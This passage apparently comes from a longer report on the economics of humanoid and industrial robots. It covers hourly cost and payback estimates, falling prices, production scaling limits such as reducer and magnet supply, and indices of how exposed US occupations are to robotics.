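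Robots in factory pilots cost far more. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots Built 30,000 BMWs. Here’s the ROI* cites a 2026 Bank of America figure of $90,000 to $100,000 per humanoid in a Western factory. If a robot cost $95,000 and integration cost another $95,000, with the other inputs unchanged, a human-equivalent hour would cost about $45.

Renting a robot instead of buying one lowers the cost only a little. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Figure's rental at about $1,000 a month, including maintenance and support. At that rate Figure would need almost 11 years to collect the $130,000 that Rivière and Denain give as the price, so either one of the two numbers is probably far off or Figure is subsidising its customers. If Sacra's number is right, renting would lower the cost in the first case only from $28.80 to $26.40, because the customer still pays for integration and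 supervision.

ntv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026) ran under a headline asking whether humanoids will work around the clock for two dollars an hour. A $1,000 monthly rental does come to $2.40 per hour over 5,000 running hours, but that pays only for the machine.

Few households pay anyone for chores, so homes need a different calculation. A family that runs a rented NEO for two hours a day pays about $8.20 for each hour it runs. At a fifth of human speed, that is $41 for chores a person could do in an hour. Running it eight hours a day would cut this to about $10, and the robot would do as much each day as a person does in roughly an hour and a half. Its slowness matters less if the family is out. However, Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO lasts four hours on a charge and still needs human help. Rivière and Denain think a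 robot that folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90% reliability would have a large market even at around $20,000.

### How fast prices are falling

The steepest price falls come from averages that mix different robots. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023, all full-size H1s, at nearly 600,000 yuan each. In the first three quarters of 2025 its average humanoid price was 167,600 yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). The average fell 72% in two years, but Unitree introduced the much smaller G1 in between.

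The price of a single model has fallen more slowly. McKay reports in *Unitree Launches Production Version of G1 Humanoid Robot* that the production G1 cost $16,000 when it went on sale in 2024. It now costs $13,500, a fall of about 8% a year. Between the full-size H1, at roughly $83,000 in 2023, and the full-size H2, at $29,900, the price fell by a little under 30% a year, but these are different machines, and one figure is an average sale price while the other is a list price. The price of a given robot body is probably falling at a rate between those two.

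Prices could drop further without any advance in manufacturing. Unitree's gross margin was 60% in 2025, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). A competitor with the same costs and a 20% margin could charge half as much. SemiAnalysis, which examined the design of Unitree's robot and estimated the cost of its parts, has heard of deals well under $20,000. It also says the company's humanoids have a reputation for imperfect reliability.

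None of these series adjusts for quality, which for an employer mostly means how much work the machine does. The natural adjustment is to divide price by relative speed. If a software update doubles a robot's speed at the same price, the adjusted price halves, and so does the supervision needed for each unit of work. In the first case, doubling the speed saves $14.40 an hour, while halving the robot's price saves $2.40.

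### Integration and wear

The example's $60,000 of integration is twice the robot's price, or 67% of the combined cost, near the top of Bieller's 50–70% range. The first case would come to $24.00 if integration cost only as much as the robot, and to $38.40 if it cost four times as much, the low end of what one large robot maker reported in 2020. These ratios come from conventional robot cells. There is hardly any evidence for humanoids, although Robozaps, a reseller, writes that integration, training and support can bring the total to several times the sticker price, without giving a breakdown.

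Better models can lower integration cost, and so can building the same station many times. If designing and certifying a packing station costs $600,000, that cost comes to $60,000 per station for a firm that builds ten identical ones and $10,000 for a firm that builds sixty. A large warehouse company might therefore reach the second row of the table with today's models, while a workshop that needs one station has to wait for cheaper engineering.

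The capital charge depends on how long the equipment lasts. For an interest rate *r* and a life of *L* years,

$$a = \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-L}}$$

At 10% interest, the annual capital charge is 0.40 of the purchase price for a robot that lasts 3 years, 0.26 for 5 years and 0.15 for 12 years. The example therefore assumes that the robot lasts three years. The first case would cost about $19.70 with the 12-year life that the IFR uses in its counts, and about $35 with a two-year life.

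Nobody has run a learned-model humanoid long enough to know which lifetime estimate is right. Warranties hint at how long makers will stand behind their robots. The basic G1 is covered for eight months and a purchased NEO for three years, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. The three-year life in the example is at least consistent with Müller's estimate of less than five years for cheap robots. IIoT World reports that the forearm failed most often on Figure's earlier humanoid, which loaded parts at BMW's Spartanburg plant, and that Figure later redesigned the wrist electronics. Some of the integration work, such as fixtures and conveyors, may serve a second robot, which would justify a lower charge for that work.

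Running long hours also saves less when robots wear out from use rather than age. The $54 figure for one-shift operation assumes that the robot lasts three years however little it works. If it lasts 15,000 running hours instead, it would survive seven and a half years of single shifts and the cost would be about $36 an hour. Running it around the clock would still be cheaper, mostly because the owner recovers the investment sooner, but the advantage over a single shift would shrink from $25 an hour to $7.

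### Can a $30,000 robot repay itself in six weeks?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that machine labour will be very cheap. In Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is right, since the robot has to replace 1,000 hours of work and a week has 168.

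But no employee works 168 hours a week, so the robot has to do the work of about four full-time workers. The calculation also leaves out integration, maintenance, supervision, downtime and mistakes. Adding these one at a time, with the inputs from the first case, lengthens the payback as follows.

| Assumption added | Time to repay |
|---|---|
| Binder's calculation | 6 weeks |
| The robot runs 5,000 hours a year | 10 weeks |
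| It works at half human speed | 21 weeks |
| One supervisor per five robots, and $6,000 of yearly maintenance | 40 weeks |
| $60,000 of integration | 120 weeks |

The robot pays for itself in 120 weeks, about eight months before the end of its three-year life. That is a thin margin for equipment that nobody has yet run for three years. On one shift, payback would take seven and a half years.

Binder describes a world with artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. In that world it is reasonable to assume that a robot works at human speed without a supervisor, and he argues that the huge cost of programming every motion would disappear. Even if the other $60,000 of engineering remained, with $6,000 of upkeep, his robot would pay for itself in about 18 weeks. So he is right that robots would be cheap labour if AI could run them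 as well as people can, but his argument is little help in estimating what a firm could earn from a robot bought in 2026.

A consultant's blog post, Tarry Singh's *BMW just put a number on humanoid ROI*, gives a more modest figure, with current payback periods for humanoids near 14 months. For a $95,000 humanoid, that requires a net saving of about $81,000 a year, or some 2,700 hours of work at $30 an hour, with nothing spent on integration. To do that much work, a robot would need to run two shifts at around 70% of human speed, and it would need to do more to cover engineering and supervision. A 14-month payback is possible, but it is the best case for a well-chosen station, not a typical return.

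### How much work is worth automating?

Economists have studied the gap between what a machine can do and what it is worth buying one to do more carefully for computer vision, the software that interprets images, than for robots. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines visual tasks, such as checking a product for defects. It estimates how accurately a system would have to do each task, what it would cost to build one that accurate, and whether a firm would save enough in wages to justify the cost.

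At the prices of the time, only 23% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating. The researchers attributed this to the large upfront cost of the systems (Fortune, 2024). According to an article for Brookings, about 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, so most of the gap came from the cost of customising the software for each business. Integration holds back robots in much the same way.

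That study gave firms a choice between automating a task and leaving it alone. Two years later Li and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier paper, let firms choose how much to automate. In simplified form, the yearly cost of a task is

$$C = (1 - Vq)\,B + K(q)$$

where *B* is the pay that now goes into the task, *V* is the share of the work that is visual, *q* is the share of the visual work that the system takes over, and *K* is the cost of building and running a system good enough to do that. The firm picks the *q* that makes *C* smallest.

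To estimate *K*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model in 80 configurations, varying the data, the training time, the model's size and the number of categories it had to tell apart. They then used a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the jobs to find out how often workers make mistakes, and required the system to be at least as accurate as the workers.

Estimating the labour saved by a less accurate system required another assumption, that a worker's time falls in proportion to the uncertainty the system removes. If software narrows 500 possible species to ten, it removes about 63% of the uncertainty by the standard mathematical measure, and the worker saves roughly that share of the time. Laboratory experiments on reaction times give the assumption some support, but it may overstate the savings in practice because the worker still has to open the picture and look at it.

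The results show that returns to a larger system diminish quickly. For a yes-or-no judgement, a small system saved 80% of the labour, while one with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size saved 91%. For a choice among 500 options, the same upgrade raised the saving from 35% to 75%.

For a firm that builds a system only for itself, 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating, 8.4% partly and 2.4% completely. The earlier study's figure was 23%, but the drop doesn't show a trend because the two studies model costs differently.

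### Why stopping short of full automation is often cheapest

The reason is that each further step in accuracy costs more and saves less. Suppose, again for illustration, that a packing job costs a firm $100,000 a year in labour, and that engineers can get a robot to handle 90% of the items for $20,000, 97% for $60,000 or 99.5% for $200,000. With a capital charge of 0.4, those sums come to $8,000, $24,000 and $80,000 a year. Leaving aside the robot's own cost, which is the same each time, the net savings are:

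| Items handled | One site | Ten sites sharing the engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $82,000 | $892,000 |
| 97% | $73,000 | $946,000 |
| 99.5% | $19,500 | $915,000 |

A single site does best when the robot handles 90% of the work and a person does the rest. The best share is 97% for ten sites and would be 99.5% for a hundred.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. The share of pay for vision tasks that was worth automating rose from 10.8% when each firm had its own system to 96.7% when all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared one. When the whole economy shared one, the share reached 99.6%, nearly all of it through full automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but their figures suggest that this applies mainly to firms that have to pay for their own systems. Vision software can already be shared widely, and general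 AI models can now do many visual checks without custom training, so the 10.8% figure is probably too low today. Even the highest estimate comes to less than 4% of all American pay, because most work isn't visual.

Sharing a model among many customers should cut costs less for robots than for vision software, because every site still has to buy arms, fit conveyors and pass a safety inspection. A firm with one or two robots will therefore often do best to automate only the easy 90% of a task, as long as the person who handles the other 10% has useful work to do in between.

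## How many robots are being made, and how fast could output rise?

Even if robots cost less than workers, they can spread only as fast as manufacturers build them. Manufacturers already build conventional robot arms by the hundred thousand. They build far fewer humanoids, but humanoid output has been growing much faster.

### Industrial robots

Factories installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and 354,000 of them (59%) were in China. IFR reports that China installed almost 60,000 more robots than in 2024, which accounts for nearly all of the world increase. Installations outside China stayed at a little under 250,000, because growth in the United States (12%), India (15%) and Brazil (38%) only made up for declines elsewhere, including 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Growth in world installations therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese manufacturers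 invest, and could stop if that investment slumped.

Chinese makers sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China, 15% more than in 2024. Their share still fell from 57% to 55%, so foreign makers' sales there must have risen by about a quarter. China already had a stock of about 2 million robots from earlier years, roughly 4.5 times Japan's, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

The federation expects installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. At that pace they would double in ten years. Arm makers can evidently supply this growth, so production capacity isn't limiting conventional robots.

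### Robots per worker, and why South Korea's figure fell

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR published two sets of figures in 2026. The older set is from IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* and, for China, from RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*. The newer set is from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, a Spanish trade report.

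| Country | April 2026 release | November 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 |
| China | 166 | 193 |

The November release also has the United States at 323, the European Union at 240 and the world at 152.

South Korea's robot density fell 13% between the two releases, and IFR gave no reason when it announced the new figure. Korean factories probably did not lose 13% of their robots. They have about 400,000, according to *40만대 로봇, 수명 다하면 어디로?* (설, 2026), an article on worn-out robots, so a 13% drop would be around 50,000. Since factories also installed 30,000 new robots in 2025, they would have had to retire about 80,000 that year, or nearly three years' worth of purchases. Under IFR's 12-year rule, only one year's purchases retire at a time. A 14% rise in manufacturing employees could also explain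 the drop in density, but a real increase that large in one year is hardly credible. Most likely, IFR switched to a broader count of employees.

IFR has revised its robot density figures before. *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world. China dropped to 22nd when IFR adopted updated labour data from the country's statistics bureau, and now ranks 19th based on employment figures from the national economic census. The 2024 release also gave a record world average of 162 robots per 10,000 employees, but the "new peak" in the November 2026 release is 152, so only figures from the same release are safe to compare.

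The number of robots in use is also uncertain. 설 points out that Korea keeps no separate count of scrapped robots and supposes that factories replace them after seven to ten years. Korea has installed about 31,000 a year since 2019. If robots there lasted only seven years, about 217,000 would be in use, roughly half the usual estimate.

Still, density gives a rough idea of how many more conventional robots factories could use. The world has five million robots, or 152 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, which implies about 330 million such employees. If every country had as many robots per employee as the United States, the world would have 10.6 million, and at Germany's density it would have 15.4 million. If annual installations stay steady, there would be 7.2 million robots by 2036, or about 220 per 10,000 employees, which is still less than the European Union has now.

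### Service robots

Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots, mostly machines that guide visitors or give information, came second, and floor cleaners third. Nearly all of these robots do their jobs by moving around, which fits the evidence that robot navigation is much more advanced than manipulation. In the United States, customers already rent such robots more often than they buy them.

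### Counting humanoids

IFR estimates 2025 humanoid robot sales at about 7,000, while Epoch AI estimates that makers produced about 16,000 that year.

Much of the gap comes from definitions. The federation counts only machines taller than 140 cm, which excludes one of the most popular models, Unitree's G1, at about 130 cm. Yicai's *2025年全球售出约7000台人形机器人* (2026) explains that the federation also excludes consumer, military and medical humanoids. Some robots are never sold, because companies such as Tesla keep them for their own factories. Trackers also have to decide whether to count a humanoid torso on wheels, and whether to record a robot when the maker builds it, ships it or gets paid for it.

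Trackers' counts for the first half of 2026 range from roughly 22,000 to 30,000. Even the lowest exceeds Epoch's figure for the whole of 2025. If the second half matches the first, 2026 output will be about three to four times that of 2025. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for the year would require second-half output two to three times that of the first half.

### Who buys humanoids

CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), citing IFR, reports that institutions and companies bought most of the 7,000 full-size humanoids to develop and improve AI models. IFR also describes these robots as intended for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment. Both statements can be true if the makers design the robots for work and the buyers mostly use them to collect data.

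Smaller humanoids do even less paid work, judging by the uses Unitree lists in its prospectus. Government money also plays a part. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes robotics central to industrial policy, and local governments there have paid for centres where people teleoperate humanoids all day to record training data.

The sales data put a rough upper limit on how many humanoids did productive work. If "most" means at least half, then no more than 3,500 full-size humanoids went to all other buyers in 2025. Many of those were in pilots, and IFR says most current applications are specialised and often need teleoperation. A fair guess is that one or two thousand did work that somebody would otherwise have paid a person to do. Factories installed at least 300 times as many industrial robots that year.

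Laboratories and data centres can double their purchases several times while the market is this small, but they will not buy millions of robots. Humanoid output can keep growing at its present rate only if the robots become useful to ordinary employers.

### Output today and how quickly it doubles

The most detailed public study of how fast production could grow comes from the two Epoch researchers who reviewed robot abilities in February 2026. Two months later, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output and doubling times for five kinds of robot. If output doubles every $T$ months, it grows each year by a factor of

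$$m = 2^{12/T}$$

which gives the last column below.

| Type | 2025 output | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3 |

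Their figure for arms predates IFR's count of just over 600,000. They trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one, because quadrupeds have real customers in inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, have also undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, selling entry-level quadrupeds for about $1,600.

Denain and Rivière extend these trends to 2031 and get about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. Their own doubling times give only about 12 million quadrupeds, 73 million drones and 108 million wheeled robots. For humanoids, the doubling times give 66 million, close to their forecast, which they call highly speculative. Reaching 66 million would take twelve consecutive doublings from a base of 16,000.

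### What happened when demand jumped before

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, orders would soar and money would stop being a constraint. To estimate how output might respond, Denain and Rivière studied past shocks that forced manufacturers to make much more of a complicated product. The last column divides the yearly growth factor after the shock by the one before it.

| Case | Growth factor before | After | Ratio |
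|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the highest ratio, for rubber, and the lowest, 1.32 for drones. Leaving out rubber is reasonable, because it started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry. The drone ratio is harder to interpret. Production of small piloted attack drones grew from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, so the 1.32 probably describes a much wider class of drones.

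Applying the range to quadrupeds multiplies their yearly growth factor of 2.3 by 1.4 to 2.2. Their output would then grow 3.2- to 5.1-fold a year, doubling every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature types such as drones.

For humanoids they assume that the doubling time slows to nine months by the end of 2027, when makers would be producing about 200,000 a year. A nine-month doubling time is a yearly factor of 2.52. Three years of faster growth after a shock at that point would give:

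$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 1.4)^3 \approx 9 \text{ million}$$

$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 2.2)^3 \approx 34 \text{ million}$$

They round this to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The result depends heavily on the starting growth rate. If humanoid output were doubling only once a year by the end of 2027, the same calculation would give about 4–17 million.

The wartime comparison could underestimate or overestimate how fast robot output can rise. Investors might value cheap robot labour far more than governments valued tanks, but no government today is likely to order car makers to switch to making robots, as the United States did with weapons in 1942.

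### Building the factories

Historical growth rates don't show which step would limit robot production, so Denain and Rivière also estimate growth from the bottom up, starting with factories. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest realistic time for a new factory at six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing car plant is quicker than building a new one. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles.

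They base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics aims to build 10,000 robots a year. Assuming it reaches 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, equal to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

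RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500 a year, making the same ten million would take about 250 Texas-sized factories. The lower estimate is believable for a mature industry because it is similar to car plants, but nobody has yet built humanoids at close to that density.

Denain and Rivière's estimate that the factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, based on battery and car plants, looks too low. RoboFab has a planned staff of 500, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. They acknowledge that RoboFab implies a higher number but expect economies of scale to lower it. Even 800,000 people would be about a quarter of one percent of the world's manufacturing workforce, so hiring should delay growth less than construction does.

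### Running out of gearboxes

A humanoid needs many kinds of parts, and the scarcest one sets the limit. If the world makes $S_j$ units of part $j$ each year and each robot needs $n_j$ of them, then

$$\text{maximum robots per year} = \min_j \frac{S_j}{n_j}$$

The scarcest parts are reducers, the gear units between motors and joints that lower speed and increase turning force. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, mainly for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, of which the world makes about 2 million a year. Current production of either type is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year.

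| Part | Humanoids per year that current supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (compact, for wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors; high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million each |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws; lead screws | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
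| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the entire world supply, but they will have to share it with makers of other robots that need the same parts. A typical industrial arm has a reducer at every joint, so arm makers already buy a few million reducers a year. If humanoid makers could get only half of the planetary and cycloidal reducers, the ceiling would be 250,000.

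In early 2026, makers were shipping humanoids at a rate of 44,000 to 60,000 a year. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach the limit of 500,000 in the second half of 2028. However, many of today's humanoids are small and probably need fewer or lighter reducers than the full-size machine in the estimate.

The estimated ceiling on output is based on a robot with fairly simple hands. Tesla, however, is putting dozens of small actuators into Optimus's hands. Denain and Rivière think that if other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, which would lower the ceiling. They add that early customers in warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and that better software has often made up for simple grippers.

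Suppliers can also expand. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, whereas computer chips need nanometres, and they can be made without clean rooms. Chinese suppliers accept lower margins than established Japanese suppliers and work close to the robot makers who buy from them. On current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to reach at least twice its present level by 2028 and four times by 2030, enough for 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. With a demand shock, they think 10 to 30 times the present level is plausible, enough for 5–15 million a year.

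By then other parts would be scarce as well. To build 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need eight times its current output of torque sensors and encoders, and nearly seven times its output of roller screws. Denain and Rivière treat these shortages as smaller problems, partly because public figures probably understate how much suppliers already produce. That is plausible, but the upper part of their range still depends on several industries expanding at the same time.

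### Batteries, magnets and China

Battery supply does not constrain humanoid production. Factories make about 2 billion kWh of batteries a year, and 10 million humanoids with 2 kWh packs would use 1% of that.

Magnets are more of a worry, and Denain and Rivière don't discuss them. The compact motors in robot joints use permanent magnets containing neodymium, a rare-earth metal. One figure in circulation is 3.5–4 kg of these magnets per humanoid, though 설 warns against treating it as typical because the amount varies so much with a robot's size, joints and motors. At 4 kg each, half a million humanoids a year would need 2,000 tonnes, and 10 million would need 40,000. World output is probably above 200,000 tonnes a year, so magnet makers could easily supply half a million humanoids, but 10 million would compete seriously with electric cars and wind turbines for them.

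The more immediate risk is political, because China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk told investors that month that the rule was affecting production of Optimus. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, but suspended them in November for one year. A robot maker planning a factory outside China in 2026 could not know which rules would apply when the factory opened.

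A licence system hurts foreign robot makers more than Chinese ones, which can buy magnets at home. Tight controls would therefore probably shift production towards China more than reduce world output. Manufacturers elsewhere could design motors with weaker magnets, but these motors would be heavier, which is a handicap in a robot that has to carry its own arms and legs.

### The range for 2030

Denain and Rivière consider both factories and parts to estimate, for each type of robot, a range for the yearly production rate the world could reach by the end of 2030 if demand jumped hugely at the end of 2027.

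| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid numbers are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime comparison because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of growth at full speed.

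The range depends on the strong assumptions that robots become able to do most manual tasks, that buyers want practically unlimited numbers of them, and that investors supply whatever money the expansion takes. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the expansion without help from superintelligent AI or robots that build other robots, either of which could make it faster. They present the result as what could happen after a shock and don't estimate how likely the shock is.

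The shock will probably come later than the end of 2027. In the RoboColosseum trials of autumn 2026, robots still failed at most improvised tasks, and a 2027 shock would require them to be doing most manual work little more than a year later. That is conceivable, because general AI models are improving quickly. If the shock came at the end of 2029, the same reasoning would give a similar range for the end of 2032, or a higher one if suppliers had expanded in the meantime.

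The number of robots in use would also lag well behind the yearly production rate. If humanoid output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030, makers would build about 6 million over those three years. Working at human speed for 5,000 hours a year, those robots would do as much work as 15 million full-time workers, or less than 5% of the number of people now employed in manufacturing.

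The total could be much larger by 2036. If a shock came at the end of 2029 and output held at 7.5 million a year from the end of 2032, makers would have built about 36 million humanoids by the end of 2036. If each lasted three years, about 22 million would be in use. Making robots last longer would therefore enlarge the robot workforce as much as building several extra waves of factories.

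## How much work is exposed to more capable robots?

Millions of robots would matter to the economy only if there were enough work for them to take over. Economists estimate how much there is by measuring exposure, the extent to which a job's abilities or tasks overlap with what robots can do or may come to do. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, since a robot that could do a task may still cost too much or fail to satisfy regulators. Two recent estimates of the share of US working hours that robots could take over are 13% and 34%. They probably differ because the researchers set different standards for when a robot can do a task.

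### Building an index from abilities

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) scored 774 American occupations to find which would draw most on the capabilities that researchers are now trying to give robots. They assumed that robots will gain these capabilities.

The study used a language model to condense the categories in 78 papers, industry reports and standards documents into 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, tool use, moving over ground and sensing force. Its job data come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupation database, which rates each occupation on 52 human abilities, from manual dexterity to written expression.

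Another language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). The researchers told it to ignore cost and how well present robots work. The model rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, playing the roles of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. The researchers averaged each pair's ratings and divided by four to get a score between 0 and 1.

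Adding an ability's 16 scores, one for each robotics capability, shows how closely that ability relates to robotics as a whole. Manual dexterity totals 7.00 out of a possible 16, with 1 from each of the four manipulation capabilities and 3 from the other twelve combined. Spatial orientation, which means knowing where you are in relation to the things around you, has the highest total at 11.75, and written expression has the lowest at 0.31.

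An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of these 52 totals. An ability gets more weight if it is important to the job and if the job demands a high level of it:

$$E_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a\, I_{oa}\, L_{oa}}{\sum_a I_{oa}\, L_{oa}}$$

Here $R_a$ is the total for ability $a$, and $I_{oa}$ and $L_{oa}$ are O\*NET's ratings of how important that ability is in occupation $o$ and what level the job needs. The researchers then rescaled the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations.

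Airline pilots rank 14th in the index, above bus drivers, because flying relies on spatial orientation (11.75), depth perception (8.35) and precise control of a machine (7.39), which are among the five abilities most related to robotics. A job that needed only those three, in equal measure, would average 9.2 before rescaling, while one that needed only oral expression, clear speech and written comprehension would average 1.3. Telemarketers, who depend on language abilities like these, rank third from last. Regulators still require pilots in the cockpit, and the index leaves regulation out, so the pilots' rank doesn't indicate when a machine might replace them.

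The ranking is fairly robust. A different language model produced nearly the same occupation scores (a correlation of 0.98). Seven people who rated 50 of the pairs put them in much the same order as the model, but rated most of them as more closely related than it did. Sartor and colleagues therefore advise using the index only to rank jobs.

They also tried a much cruder index, in which the 19 physical and movement abilities count as 1 and the other 33 as 0. Its ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the full index's ranking. The full index therefore mostly sorts jobs by how physical they are, and the 16 capabilities refine the order in cases such as the pilots.

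### The most exposed jobs and workers

Pile-driver operators are the most exposed occupation, followed by machine sewers and hand sewers. Forklift drivers, truck drivers, loggers and crane operators are also in the top 20. University teachers make up most of the bottom 20. Among 250 industries, logging, trucking and coal mining are the most exposed, warehousing is 20th, and legal services are last.

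About 18% of workers are in high-exposure industries, meaning those that score more than half a standard deviation above the average industry. The share is 7% in the District of Columbia, 12% in New York, 23% in Indiana and 24% in Kentucky. Because the scores are relative, some industries would count as high-exposure even if robots could do hardly anything, so the 18% is not the share of work that robots could do. The figure also leaves out physical workers in other industries, such as school cleaners and hospital porters.

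Exposed jobs tend to pay less, but the relationship is weak. Exposure scores average +0.23 in the lowest-paid twentieth of occupations and −0.65 in the highest-paid twentieth. The relationship is weak partly because some of the lowest-paid work, such as looking after children, is only moderately exposed, while construction is more exposed and pays fairly well. Exposure varies more with education, from an average of +0.85 in the occupations that require the least to −1.22 in those that require the most. Occupations with few women average +1.11, and those with the most women average −0.48.

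The jobs most exposed to robots tend to be the least exposed to language models. Sartor and colleagues ranked 22 job families by robot exposure and by an earlier index of exposure to language models, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.93. Construction and extraction jobs are the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models, while computer and mathematical jobs are near the opposite extreme on both. In tests where workers rated language models' output, the models could complete about 52% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs well enough to use without editing, compared with 12% in construction.

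*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects, and do well at much that people find hard. It scores about 19,000 tasks on features that make them easy or hard for AI to learn, such as how much data exists and how much of the skill is tacit, meaning people can't put it into words. Maintenance, agriculture and construction had the lowest exposure scores.

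Sartor and colleagues rank those jobs among the highest, but the two results are compatible because a capable robot could do much of the work in construction, which is also among the hardest places to develop one. A high robot score is therefore poor evidence that automation will come soon.

### When a task needs several abilities at once

The formula adds capabilities together, so a robot that lacks one of them loses only part of its score. In practice, lacking one capability can make the whole task impossible. For example, a robot can't replace the trap under a kitchen sink unless it can reach into the cupboard, see the joint, turn a wrench and feel when the thread catches.

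Sartor and colleagues measured how much each capability matters by removing it and recalculating the ranking. Touch and force sensing mattered least, since removing it moved the average occupation by only 0.4 percentile points. Rodney Brooks, however, thinks a lack of touch will hold robots back. His view could be consistent with the index, because the index counts how many jobs use a capability, and a robot may need touch to finish a task that seems to require only grasping.

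Removing all four manipulation capabilities together moves the average occupation 11.6 points, 2.5 times the sum of the effects of removing them one by one. That fits the engineering evidence that manipulation is robots' weak point, but it doesn't show how well a robot must manipulate things before an employer can use it.

### What robots have already shown they can do

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, measures exposure to robots that already exist. They used a language model to assess whether robots that have been demonstrated could do each physical task in O\*NET, then weighted the tasks by the time workers spend on them. Physical tasks fill 46% of American working hours, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. By this measure, robots can do 74% of that work, or about 34%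 of all working hours.

The 34% seems at odds with the RoboColosseum trials, in which robots failed at most improvised tasks, because the two define success differently. Most of the 34% applies only in limited settings. The researchers separate tasks a robot can do only in a place designed for it, such as an assembly line, from tasks it can do in a fairly orderly place, such as a warehouse, or in an unpredictable one, such as a road. A robot engineered for one task in one factory would count towards Anthropic's total but would fail nearly everything in a test like RoboColosseum.

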